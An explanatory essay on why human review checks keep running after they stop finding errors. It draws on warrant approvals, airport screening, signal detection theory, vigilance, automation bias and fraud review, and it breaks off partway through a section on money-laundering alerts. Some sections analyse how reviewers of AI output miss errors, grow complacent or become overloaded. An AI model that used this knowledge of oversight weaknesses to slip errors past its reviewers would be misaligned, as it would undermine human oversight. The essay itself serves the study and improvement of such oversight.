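# Why human review steps persist after they stop catching errors

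## What does it mean for a human check to stop catching anything?

A human review step is a point in a process where a person must look at an item before it goes further. The item may be a payment, a social media post, a piece of software or the output of an AI system. Organizations add these steps mostly to catch errors that the rest of the process misses. Over the years, some reviewers come to approve nearly everything. The earlier work may be excellent, or the reviewers may be *rubber-stamping*, which means approving items without examining them enough to find an error. Anyone deciding whether to keep, repair or drop the step needs to know which is happening.

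Search warrants are a well-documented case. To search a home or phone, police in the United States generally have to swear to their grounds in a written affidavit, and a judge has to agree that it shows probable cause. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analyzed more than 33,000 applications submitted through Utah's electronic warrant system over three years. Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% in the end. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds of opening it.

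The Utah judiciary disputes the study. In a statement in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that, by its own figures, reviews take about 12 minutes on average. An average of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be true of the same reviews if a minority run very long. The complaint about inaccurate data remains unresolved.

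Even if the 98% figure is right, it is equally consistent with police who almost never file a bad application and with police who file many that hurried judges approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect some of both, and they concede that they have no true measure of the applications' quality. They did find that some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%, so the judges as a group were not approving applications blindly. But the strict and lenient judges did not see the same mix of applications, because several officers described holding one back until a more favorable judge came on shift. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with thin grounds. In one, police wanted DNA from two people in a car because a stolen gun lay under a seat, and the affidavit gave no clear reason why DNA would help.

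### The basic quantities

The *base rate* is the share of items reaching a reviewer that are bad. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a finding that 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, contained hallucinations, or made-up content. At that rate, a doctor who reads a thousand summaries will see about 15 bad ones.

The *hit rate*, or detection power, is the share of bad items reaching the reviewer that the reviewer flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good items that the reviewer flags. A *planted-error test*, in which someone slips known bad items into the reviewer's normal work, can measure both. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each verdict. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct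 verdicts.

*Yield* is the number of bad items found per item reviewed, and it equals the base rate times the hit rate. As a purely arithmetic illustration, if a reviewer as accurate as those experts checked the clinical summaries, the yield would be 1.47% × 44%, or 0.65%, which is about one bad summary found per 155 reviewed. The reviewer would also object to about 15 sound summaries for every bad one found, because sound summaries are far more common.

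A *unique catch* is a bad item that the reviewer flags and that no other check would have stopped. If a reviewer flags 30 fraudulent payments and the card network would have blocked 12 of them anyway, the reviewer has made 18 unique catches.

### Four reasons for an empty log

A log of approvals usually records how many items were reviewed and how many were flagged. If the flags are correct, dividing the number flagged by the number reviewed gives the yield. The yield is the base rate (the share of items that are bad) multiplied by the hit rate (the share of bad items the reviewer flags), so nobody can work out either rate from the yield alone. The log also has no record of bad items that never arrived.

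A check may therefore find almost nothing because few bad items arrive, because the reviewer misses them, because another layer already stops them, or because expecting a check keeps people from making errors or committing abuse (*deterrence*). In each row of the table below, the reviewer reads a million items and flags one.

| Why the log is nearly empty | Bad items there would be without the reviewer | Bad items reaching the reviewer | Found | Let through | Extra bad items let through if the reviewer goes |
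|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bad items exist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The reviewer misses them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 1 |
| An earlier filter stops them | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The check deters them | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The four cases produce identical logs but require quite different decisions. A sharper reviewer would stop up to 999 more bad items where the current one is missing errors, and no more in the other cases. Removing the reviewer would let one more bad item through in each case except where the review acts as a deterrent, where it would let through a thousand more.

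Real checks mix these causes. From January to September 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) screened air passengers from certain badly affected countries for COVID-19 by taking their temperature, asking a few questions and looking at them. *Risk Assessment and Management of COVID-19 Among Travelers* (Dollard, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that staff screened 766,044 travelers and referred 298 for assessment. Of those, 35 were tested and nine tested positive, about one per 85,000 travelers screened.

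All four explanations could account for part of that figure. Few travelers may have carried the virus at the time. Symptom screening misses infected people who have no symptoms or have taken something for a fever. Other channels, such as airline reports of ill passengers, found 14 more cases. Travel notices, entry restrictions and the airport measures themselves may have discouraged sick people from flying. Dollard and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed because they could not find out what happened to most of the travelers whom screeners cleared.

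Some of the missing information later came from Colorado. In *COVID-19 cases reported in Colorado following screening at selected US airports*, Shaum, Harlow and colleagues (2023) compared the records of 8,272 screened travelers bound for the state with its register of COVID-19 cases. They found 14 people with a confirmed case within 14 days of arrival, or about one in 590. This rate is not strictly comparable with one in 85,000, because some of the 14 may have caught the virus after landing and 13 of them arrived in March alone. But four reported that their symptoms began the day they landed, and the screening detected none of them. The low detection rate was therefore partly due to missed cases, which the airports' own count did not show.

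A log can also mislead because the counting starts too late. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests for surveillance and searches in intelligence cases, has long had a reputation as a rubber stamp. In a letter to Congress, the US Department of Justice (2026) reported that it filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance in 2025, and that the court approved surveillance in all of them, changing the proposed orders in eight. The letter also includes a count by the administrative office of the federal courts, which starts from the proposed applications that the government must normally submit a week ahead. The office counted 257, including some for physical searches alone. The court granted 157 as proposed and changed or refused the other 39%, modifying 82, denying 15 in part and denying three outright.

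Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, had explained the gap in letters to the Senate. A staff attorney reads the draft, questions the government about it, often by telephone, and writes up its weaknesses for the judge. The government then hears which way the judge is leaning and may amend the application or never file it, so the final log records few rejections. Over three months of 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, though Walton acknowledged that what counted as substantive could be a judgment call.

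The court also missed errors. After an audit of 29 applications the court had approved, the Justice Department reported 209 errors, four of which it considered material, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report* (2021). Lawfare, a legal publication, described the mistakes as mostly technical and said that none had affected a ruling. That makes the audit weaker evidence of bad decisions, but it is still decent evidence that factual errors could get past the court, which works from the government's account of the facts.

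### Taking a fall in yield apart

The causes also change together, as in this example. A company receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are bad. An automatic filter stops 950 of the bad items and, for simplicity, no good ones. A reviewer reads everything else, including the other 50 bad items. With a hit rate of 60%, the reviewer finds 30 of them, about one per 33,000 items read. Some years later, an improved filter stops 995 bad items, and the reviewer's hit rate has dropped to 20%. The reviewer now finds one of the five remaining bad items, or about one per million items read.

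| | Earlier | Later | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items reaching the reviewer | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Bad items found | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The number of items read hardly changes, so the yield falls thirtyfold. The better filter cuts it by a factor of ten and the weaker reviewer by a factor of three, and these multiply to give thirty. We can use logarithms to split the fall into shares, because they turn multiplied factors into sums. The filter's share is log 10 ÷ log 30, or about 68%, and the reviewer's is about 32%.

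Dividing the 29 lost finds between the filter and the reviewer gives an answer that depends on which change comes first. If the filter improves first, a reviewer still working at 60% finds three of the five remaining items, so the filter accounts for 27 of the lost finds and the reviewer's decline for two. If the reviewer declines first, the finds drop from 30 to ten, so the decline accounts for 20 and the filter for the other nine. Both calculations are correct, which is a good reason to use the factors instead.

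Measuring harm, which neither calculation does, requires counting the bad items that got past both the filter and the reviewer. There were 20 in the earlier period and four in the later one, so the process as a whole improved even though the reviewer got worse. If the reviewer had still caught 60% of the bad items, two would have got through instead of four, so the decline lets through two more bad items per million. That might justify a retraining program if the items are missed tumors, but hardly if they are mistaken refunds. A manager who has only the log can't work out any of this, because the log shows finds falling from 30 to one but omits the bad items that the reviewer passed.

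### Checks that never had detection power, and checks with another purpose

The reviewer in the example lost detection power, as people can when they look for rare errors in long runs of good items, but some checks never had any. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The bad items here are wrongful denials, and if the proof that a denial is wrong is in the unopened file, the doctor's hit rate for that error is zero. Rest or training might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but a doctor who never sees the evidence can't catch the error unless the procedure changes.

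Some checks find little and are still useful. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles that a person can fill in an automated decision besides correcting its errors. The person may be there to take responsibility for the outcome, to protect the dignity of whoever the decision affects, or to slow things down. A named decision-maker can also give the losing side someone to appeal to. Less creditably, the person may be there as a token sign that somebody has dealt with the risk, or to preserve a job. A check may also teach the people it reviews. De Figueiredo and colleagues allow that Utah's police probably learn from refusals what judges will accept, and a check that teaches well will gradually have less to catch.

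A second purpose needs its own evidence, however. The CDC's COVID-19 screening was also meant to advise travelers and to collect contact details for state health departments. Every screened traveler received a card of advice, but the CDC passed on contact details for only about 68% of them. Dollard and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete data, the number of travelers and competing priorities made it impossible to contact most of them after arrival. The CDC ended the program in September 2020. It had judged its 2014 Ebola screening more favorably. *Airport Exit and Entry Screening for Ebola* reports that in one month, officers screened 1,993 travelers from three West African countries and the CDC referred seven for medical evaluation, none of whom had Ebola. One traveler who passed through screening developed symptoms later and was diagnosed six days after arrival, according to Live Science's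 *US Airports Screened 2,000 Travelers for Ebola, But Found No Cases*. The CDC still considered the effort worthwhile for public health, according to HCPLive, a medical news site.

### Why the question matters for AI

In a *human in the loop* arrangement, a person must review or approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. This is the standard safeguard for AI, and Crootof and colleagues observe that regulators commonly respond to worries about algorithms by requiring or encouraging it. Whether it protects anybody depends on how the system's designers set it up, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of failures that the person in the loop often cannot control. Reviewers may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. As an AI system improves, its reviewer's situation becomes more like the later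 period of the worked example, with fewer errors to find and perhaps less skill at finding them. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, already approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but that figure alone is as hard to interpret as the 98% in Utah.

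## How do reviewers lose the ability to find errors?

A reviewer's hit rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling bad items from good ones, or because the reviewer sees the difference as clearly as before but wants stronger evidence before flagging anything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task.

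The theory assumes that each item strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Bad items look more suspicious on average, but some good items look worse than some bad ones, and the reviewer flags everything above a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average bad item and the average good item, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the height of the threshold above the midpoint between those averages, so a higher criterion means a more reluctant reviewer. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

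d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate falls from 80% to 50% over some years, while the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
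|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |

The reviewer now misses half the bad items instead of a fifth, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell bad items from good ones, has barely changed. They have become less willing to flag errors. Training them to spot errors would therefore help little. If they flagged items readily enough to return to their old false alarm rate of 10%, they would catch about 78% of the bad ones.

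Reluctance isn't always a fault, because flagging good items costs something too. The criterion that minimizes the total cost of mistakes is

c = ln[(good items ÷ bad items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

If one item in ten is bad and a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the best criterion for the later reviewer is ln 9 ÷ 2.05, or 1.07, almost exactly the criterion the reviewer ended up with. But the reviewer is flagging far too little if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, because the best criterion is then zero.

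### Rare errors

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for targets in pictures resembling x-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, using "prevalence" to mean the base rate.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who searched for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Ten of them could not change their first answer. I calculated the last two columns below by applying the formulas to that group's average rates. They are rough because each false alarm rate is based on only a few mistakes.

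| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The miss rate tripled with no visible change in sensitivity. The other ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. An undo button is a simple remedy for that habit, but it doesn't prevent all the misses. In Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), searchers who could correct their answers still missed many rare targets in more complicated luggage images, so habit is only part of the explanation.

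Researchers once had reason to doubt that the effect carries over to professionals. Fleck and Mitroff pointed to a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, and noted that radiologists spend far longer on an image than laboratory volunteers do. Later evidence suggested that it does carry over. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast x-rays during normal clinical work and in a setting where cancers were common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in clinical work and 12% in the other setting, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

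Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data. The finding that rarity shifts the criterion rather than sensitivity looks secure, at least for the base rates of a few percent that most of the experiments used.

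The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every item whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, almost all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Many workplaces give reviewers no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that the shift may be smaller on the job than in the laboratory. Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items into categories began to include borderline cases in a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who never learns the outcome might therefore start flagging harmless items.

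In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare. The researchers randomly assigned how often the letter appeared but could not assign mind wandering, so the share of misses it caused is less certain than the effect of rarity itself.

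Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering, a video camera pointed at the searcher and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they had not yet viewed. A second searcher helped in only some experiments. Adding more targets works better. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

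Becker and colleagues planted 50 targets among 250 ordinary searches and gave students feedback after each planted target. The students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, however, detection improved mainly for the kind planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned where to look and were not searching more thoroughly. An organization that plants the same few errors may therefore train its reviewers to find only those. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

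Rarity also affects how well reviewers detect each kind of error separately. In the mobile game *Airport Scanner*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who catches most bad items can therefore still be poor at catching a kind that appears once a year.

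### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines during the Second World War, and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Volunteers spent two hours watching for the double jumps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on military crews, reports that their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Across later studies, at least half of the eventual decline occurred within 15 minutes.

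*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, one pair of researchers attributed the drop to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and another pair attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions favored a loss of sensitivity in many kinds of task, but more recent work has challenged that.

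The argument has lasted so long partly because a reviewer who stops looking produces misleading numbers. Suppose the earlier reviewer, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, now daydreams through half the items and approves them all. The hit rate drops to 40% and the false alarm rate to 5%. Calculated sensitivity falls from 2.12 to 1.39 and the criterion rises from 0.22 to 0.95, although the reviewer judges the other half exactly as before. Klein and Feltmate make the general point that such lapses are hard to tell apart from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

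Recent experiments disagree about whether sensitivity falls over the course of a task. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), people's measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations over an 18-minute task without feedback, and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. McCarley and colleagues (2026) found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the decline. They also describe studies in which greater motivation and interest in the task slowed the decline, so motivation may matter even though exhortation didn't work for Mackworth.

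Shorter shifts and real breaks help whichever of these theories is right, so the dispute has limited practical importance for someone running a review desk. Feedback needs more care. A periodic summary seems to help reviewers stay alert, but a confirmation after every good item may teach them to expect no bad ones.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias adds a further problem, because the reviewer can lean on a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges for certain events. Some students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

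On a few occasions the aid gave no alert when an event occurred. Students with the aid missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for students without it. The 3% rate shows that the events were easy to see, so most of the aided students who missed them had evidently stopped looking unless prompted. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed about 65% of those recommendations.

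*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up by the same researchers, traced the missed events to lapses of attention, and the wrongly followed advice to a mixture of overlooking the gauges and believing that the aid had better judgment. Overlooking the gauges lowers measured sensitivity, as daydreaming does. Believing the aid has better judgment shifts the criterion, because a person who trusts a machine's "all clear" will want strong evidence before contradicting it. Holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error. Another plausible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, though that would use up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

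Seeing the machine fail may restore some of a reviewer's caution, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between.

### Too many items

Even an alert, skeptical reviewer needs enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this limit as an inequality, in which the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. A person with six working hours can review 60 items a day if each needs six minutes. If 180 arrive, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each, or review 60 properly and approve 120 unread. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors in a proper review, the second option would reduce the overall share caught to about 27%.

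Patent offices provide evidence of how having less time per item affects reviewers. Promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, and research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The drop in validity suggests that examiners were missing grounds for refusal, rather than getting better at recognizing good applications as they gained experience. An examiner who never finds the earlier invention that should disqualify an application can't refuse it on that ground, however willing they are to refuse. Haste therefore lowers sensitivity, and may well raise the criterion too.

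People reviewing AI output can have too little time to check each item carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Hiring more reviewers delays overload for less time than managers might expect. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of steady growth, but where the assumption holds, the organization eventually has to limit what reaches its reviewers or openly check only a sample.

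### Fading skills

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described a slower loss in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, especially stepping in when the machine fails. The skills needed to step in deteriorate without use. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors never did that work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

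Recent evidence from colonoscopy is consistent with reviewers losing skill when they work with AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterward. These figures measure how often doctors found adenomas, not what share of the adenomas present they found, so a healthier group of patients could have produced the same drop. The study had no control group to rule that out. However, the drop occurred within months among experienced doctors.

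In a randomized experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults. One short session cannot show what happens over a career, but the result lends some support to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because people who supervise AI need to be able to find faults.

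Neither study measured sensitivity, but a loss of skill should lower it. A reviewer who no longer recognizes errors can catch more of them only by also flagging more correct work. Regular practice without the machine is the natural remedy, but it takes time away from production, and an organization that automated to save labor will be tempted to skip it.

### Harder errors

A reviewer's hit rate can also fall even if the reviewer hasn't changed, because automatic filters tend to remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. A new filter then stops 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones before they reach the reviewer. The reviewer still catches each kind at the same rate, but more of the remaining errors are subtle, so the overall hit rate falls.

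| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the reviewer before the filter | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by the reviewer | 720 | 60 | 780 (78%) |
| Reaching the reviewer after the filter | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Found by the reviewer | 36 | 54 | 90 (41%) |

The hit rate falls from 78% to 41%. With the false alarm rate constant at 10%, measured sensitivity falls from 2.05 to 1.05, because the average bad item now looks much more like a good one. The criterion also appears to rise, from 0.25 to 0.76, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between good and bad items, which has moved. The constant false alarm rate shows that the reviewer is as willing to flag items as before. A manager who looked only at hits might retrain or replace a reviewer whose performance on each kind of error hasn't changed.

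Looking for subtle errors may gradually make a reviewer less able to detect them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* links true losses of sensitivity during a watch to signals that are hard to distinguish and to items that arrive quickly. A reviewer checking items that have passed a good filter may face both. More effort won't help much if an item contains too little evidence of the error. In that case, the reviewer needs something the filter did not have, such as the source document, a call to the customer or time to redo part of the work.

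## What does manual fraud review still catch?

Software decides most payments automatically and sends the doubtful ones to fraud reviewers, so they rarely see an obvious fraud. The best evidence on how many frauds they catch comes from one online merchant, whose reviewers caught about half of those they were sent. The evidence is much weaker for banks' money-laundering checks and for the signature comparisons that American cashiers made until 2018.

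### Online orders

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe this merchant's review process. A model scores each order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules pick out. They see the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history. They can approve the order, decline it or pass it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. That takes about ten minutes and usually settles the matter.

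Three professional analysts judged 500 past orders from the review band with the model's score hidden, then another 500 with the score shown. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real queue. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give the last two rows of the table.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False alarm rate | 18.7% | 12.0% |
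| Passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per order | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The score helped the analysts decide faster and turn away about a third fewer good customers, but they caught no more fraud. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the analysts always worked without the score first. When they also saw which details of the order had driven the score, they slowed down and felt more confident, but decided no better.

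The same three analysts had done worse in an earlier experiment. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave them orders of which half were fraudulent. The analysts caught 36% of the fraud without the score and 25% with it. With the score, 51% of their decisions were correct, about the same as chance. These low catch rates are surprising because people usually find more targets when targets are common. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix may have confused analysts who expected less fraud. Their own experiment was larger and closer to the real job, so its 49% is the better estimate, but it still comes from three analysts at one merchant.

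Neither experiment had the model decide the same orders alone, so a single cut-off somewhere between 500 and 617 might do as well as the analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, the analysts' main advantage would be that they can call the customer.

We can at least compare the analysts with the crude alternatives of approving or declining every order in the review band. After consulting the analysts, the researchers put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order's value, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks card-processor penalties and more fraud. A wrongly declined order costs about 0.8 times its value, because half of those customers pay another way and most come back. The table applies these costs to 1,000 orders of equal value, ignoring the few that analysts escalate.

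| | Frauds let through | Good orders declined | Total cost, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 850 | 680 |
| Analysts with the score | 76 | 102 | 310 |

The analysts save the value of 140 orders compared with approving everything. If the average order is worth $100, that is $14 per review, before wages, for less than a minute's work. Review beats blanket approval as long as a missed fraud costs more than about 1.1 times the order's value, well below the estimate of three times. By the same arithmetic, the merchant loses 9.1% of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring, close to the 8.9% in the experiment.

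The table also shows that the reviewer's job depends on what the software would do without review. If it would approve these orders, the analysts catch 74 frauds. If it would decline them, the analysts catch no extra fraud and instead let through 748 good customers, along with 76 frauds. A merchant that makes its software stricter can therefore change the job from catching fraud to saving sales, even if the reviewers do nothing differently.

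Industry figures are consistent with such a change. In late 2025, the Merchant Risk Council, an association of payment and fraud professionals, surveyed 1,278 people who work for online merchants. The results appear in Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), co-sponsored by two Visa businesses that sell services to merchants. On average, merchants screened 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and declined 18% of those, so reviewers let roughly four in five through. The survey has no data on what the software would have done with the screened orders, and part of the fall from 25% may have come from including more European and Latin American merchants than before.

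Merchants pay for the review and also bear most of the cost of missed fraud, because card contracts let the real cardholder dispute the charge and get the money back. These losses, and the contracts' penalties for high fraud rates, give merchants a reason to keep reviewing, but they can cut back when reviews cost more than they save. In the Visa report, 29% of merchants named minimizing operating costs as their top priority in fraud management, up from 10% two years earlier.

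### Rejected orders and the missing hit rate

An ordinary merchant can't calculate its reviewers' hit rate as the researchers did, because it can count the fraudulent orders they approve but not the ones they decline. The cardholder will probably complain about a fraudulent order that was approved, but a declined order leads to no sale and no complaint, so the merchant never learns whether it was fraudulent.

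Suppose a reviewer declines 180 of 1,000 orders, the same share as in the survey, and ten of the approved orders turn out to be fraudulent. The merchant's records would be the same in all four rows below.

| Frauds among the 180 declined orders | Good orders declined | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 95% |
| 40 | 140 | 80% |
| 10 | 170 | 50% |
| 0 | 180 | 0% |

A merchant that records every declined order as fraud will put itself in the top row, however many of those orders were legitimate. If it trains its model on those records, the model will repeat the reviewers' mistakes. The merchant could find out more by releasing a few flagged orders at random and waiting for complaints, though this would let some extra fraud through. Complaints are also an imperfect guide, because merchants in the survey believed that 17% of fraud disputes came from customers abusing the process.

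Researchers who model fraud review have to fill this gap with assumptions. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, assumes that analysts stop 85% of flagged payments made by thieves who have taken over an account, but only 55% of those that a swindler has talked the customer into making. It makes sense that the second figure is lower, since an unfamiliar device can reveal a thief, while a deceived customer authorizes the payment personally. But both percentages are guesses, as is the median review time of six minutes.

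*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) shows how much depends on the missing number. It gives the gain from automating part of a review queue, compared with reviewing everything, as

ΔU = c(N − H) − ηV<sub>FA</sub> + (1 − η)V<sub>FB</sub> − γV<sub>LB</sub>

The first term is the saving on reviews, where c is the cost of one review, N is the number of payments and H is the number that people still review. V<sub>FA</sub> is the value of fraud that the software approves, of which reviewers would have stopped a share η, their hit rate. V<sub>FB</sub> is the value of fraud that the software blocks, of which reviewers would have missed a share 1 − η. The last term is the cost of blocking legitimate payments. If the assumed hit rate rises by ten percentage points, the gain from automation falls by a tenth of V<sub>FA</sub> + V<sub>FB</sub>, the value of all the fraud that the software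 handles. A company that assumes a hit rate of 80% when the true rate is 50% could easily keep a review team that loses money.

### Money-laundering alerts

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires US banks to report suspected money laundering. Software flags unusual activity, and an analyst either dismisses the alert or investigates. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The requirement generally applies to activity involving at least $5,000, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

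Companies that sell monitoring software often say that nearly all of these alerts are false positives. Furst (2017) puts the figure at 90 to 95% in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post for the software company DataVisor, and credits the accounting firm PwC. Sudan, an executive of another technology company, gives a higher figure of over 95% in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* and credits an online legal journal.

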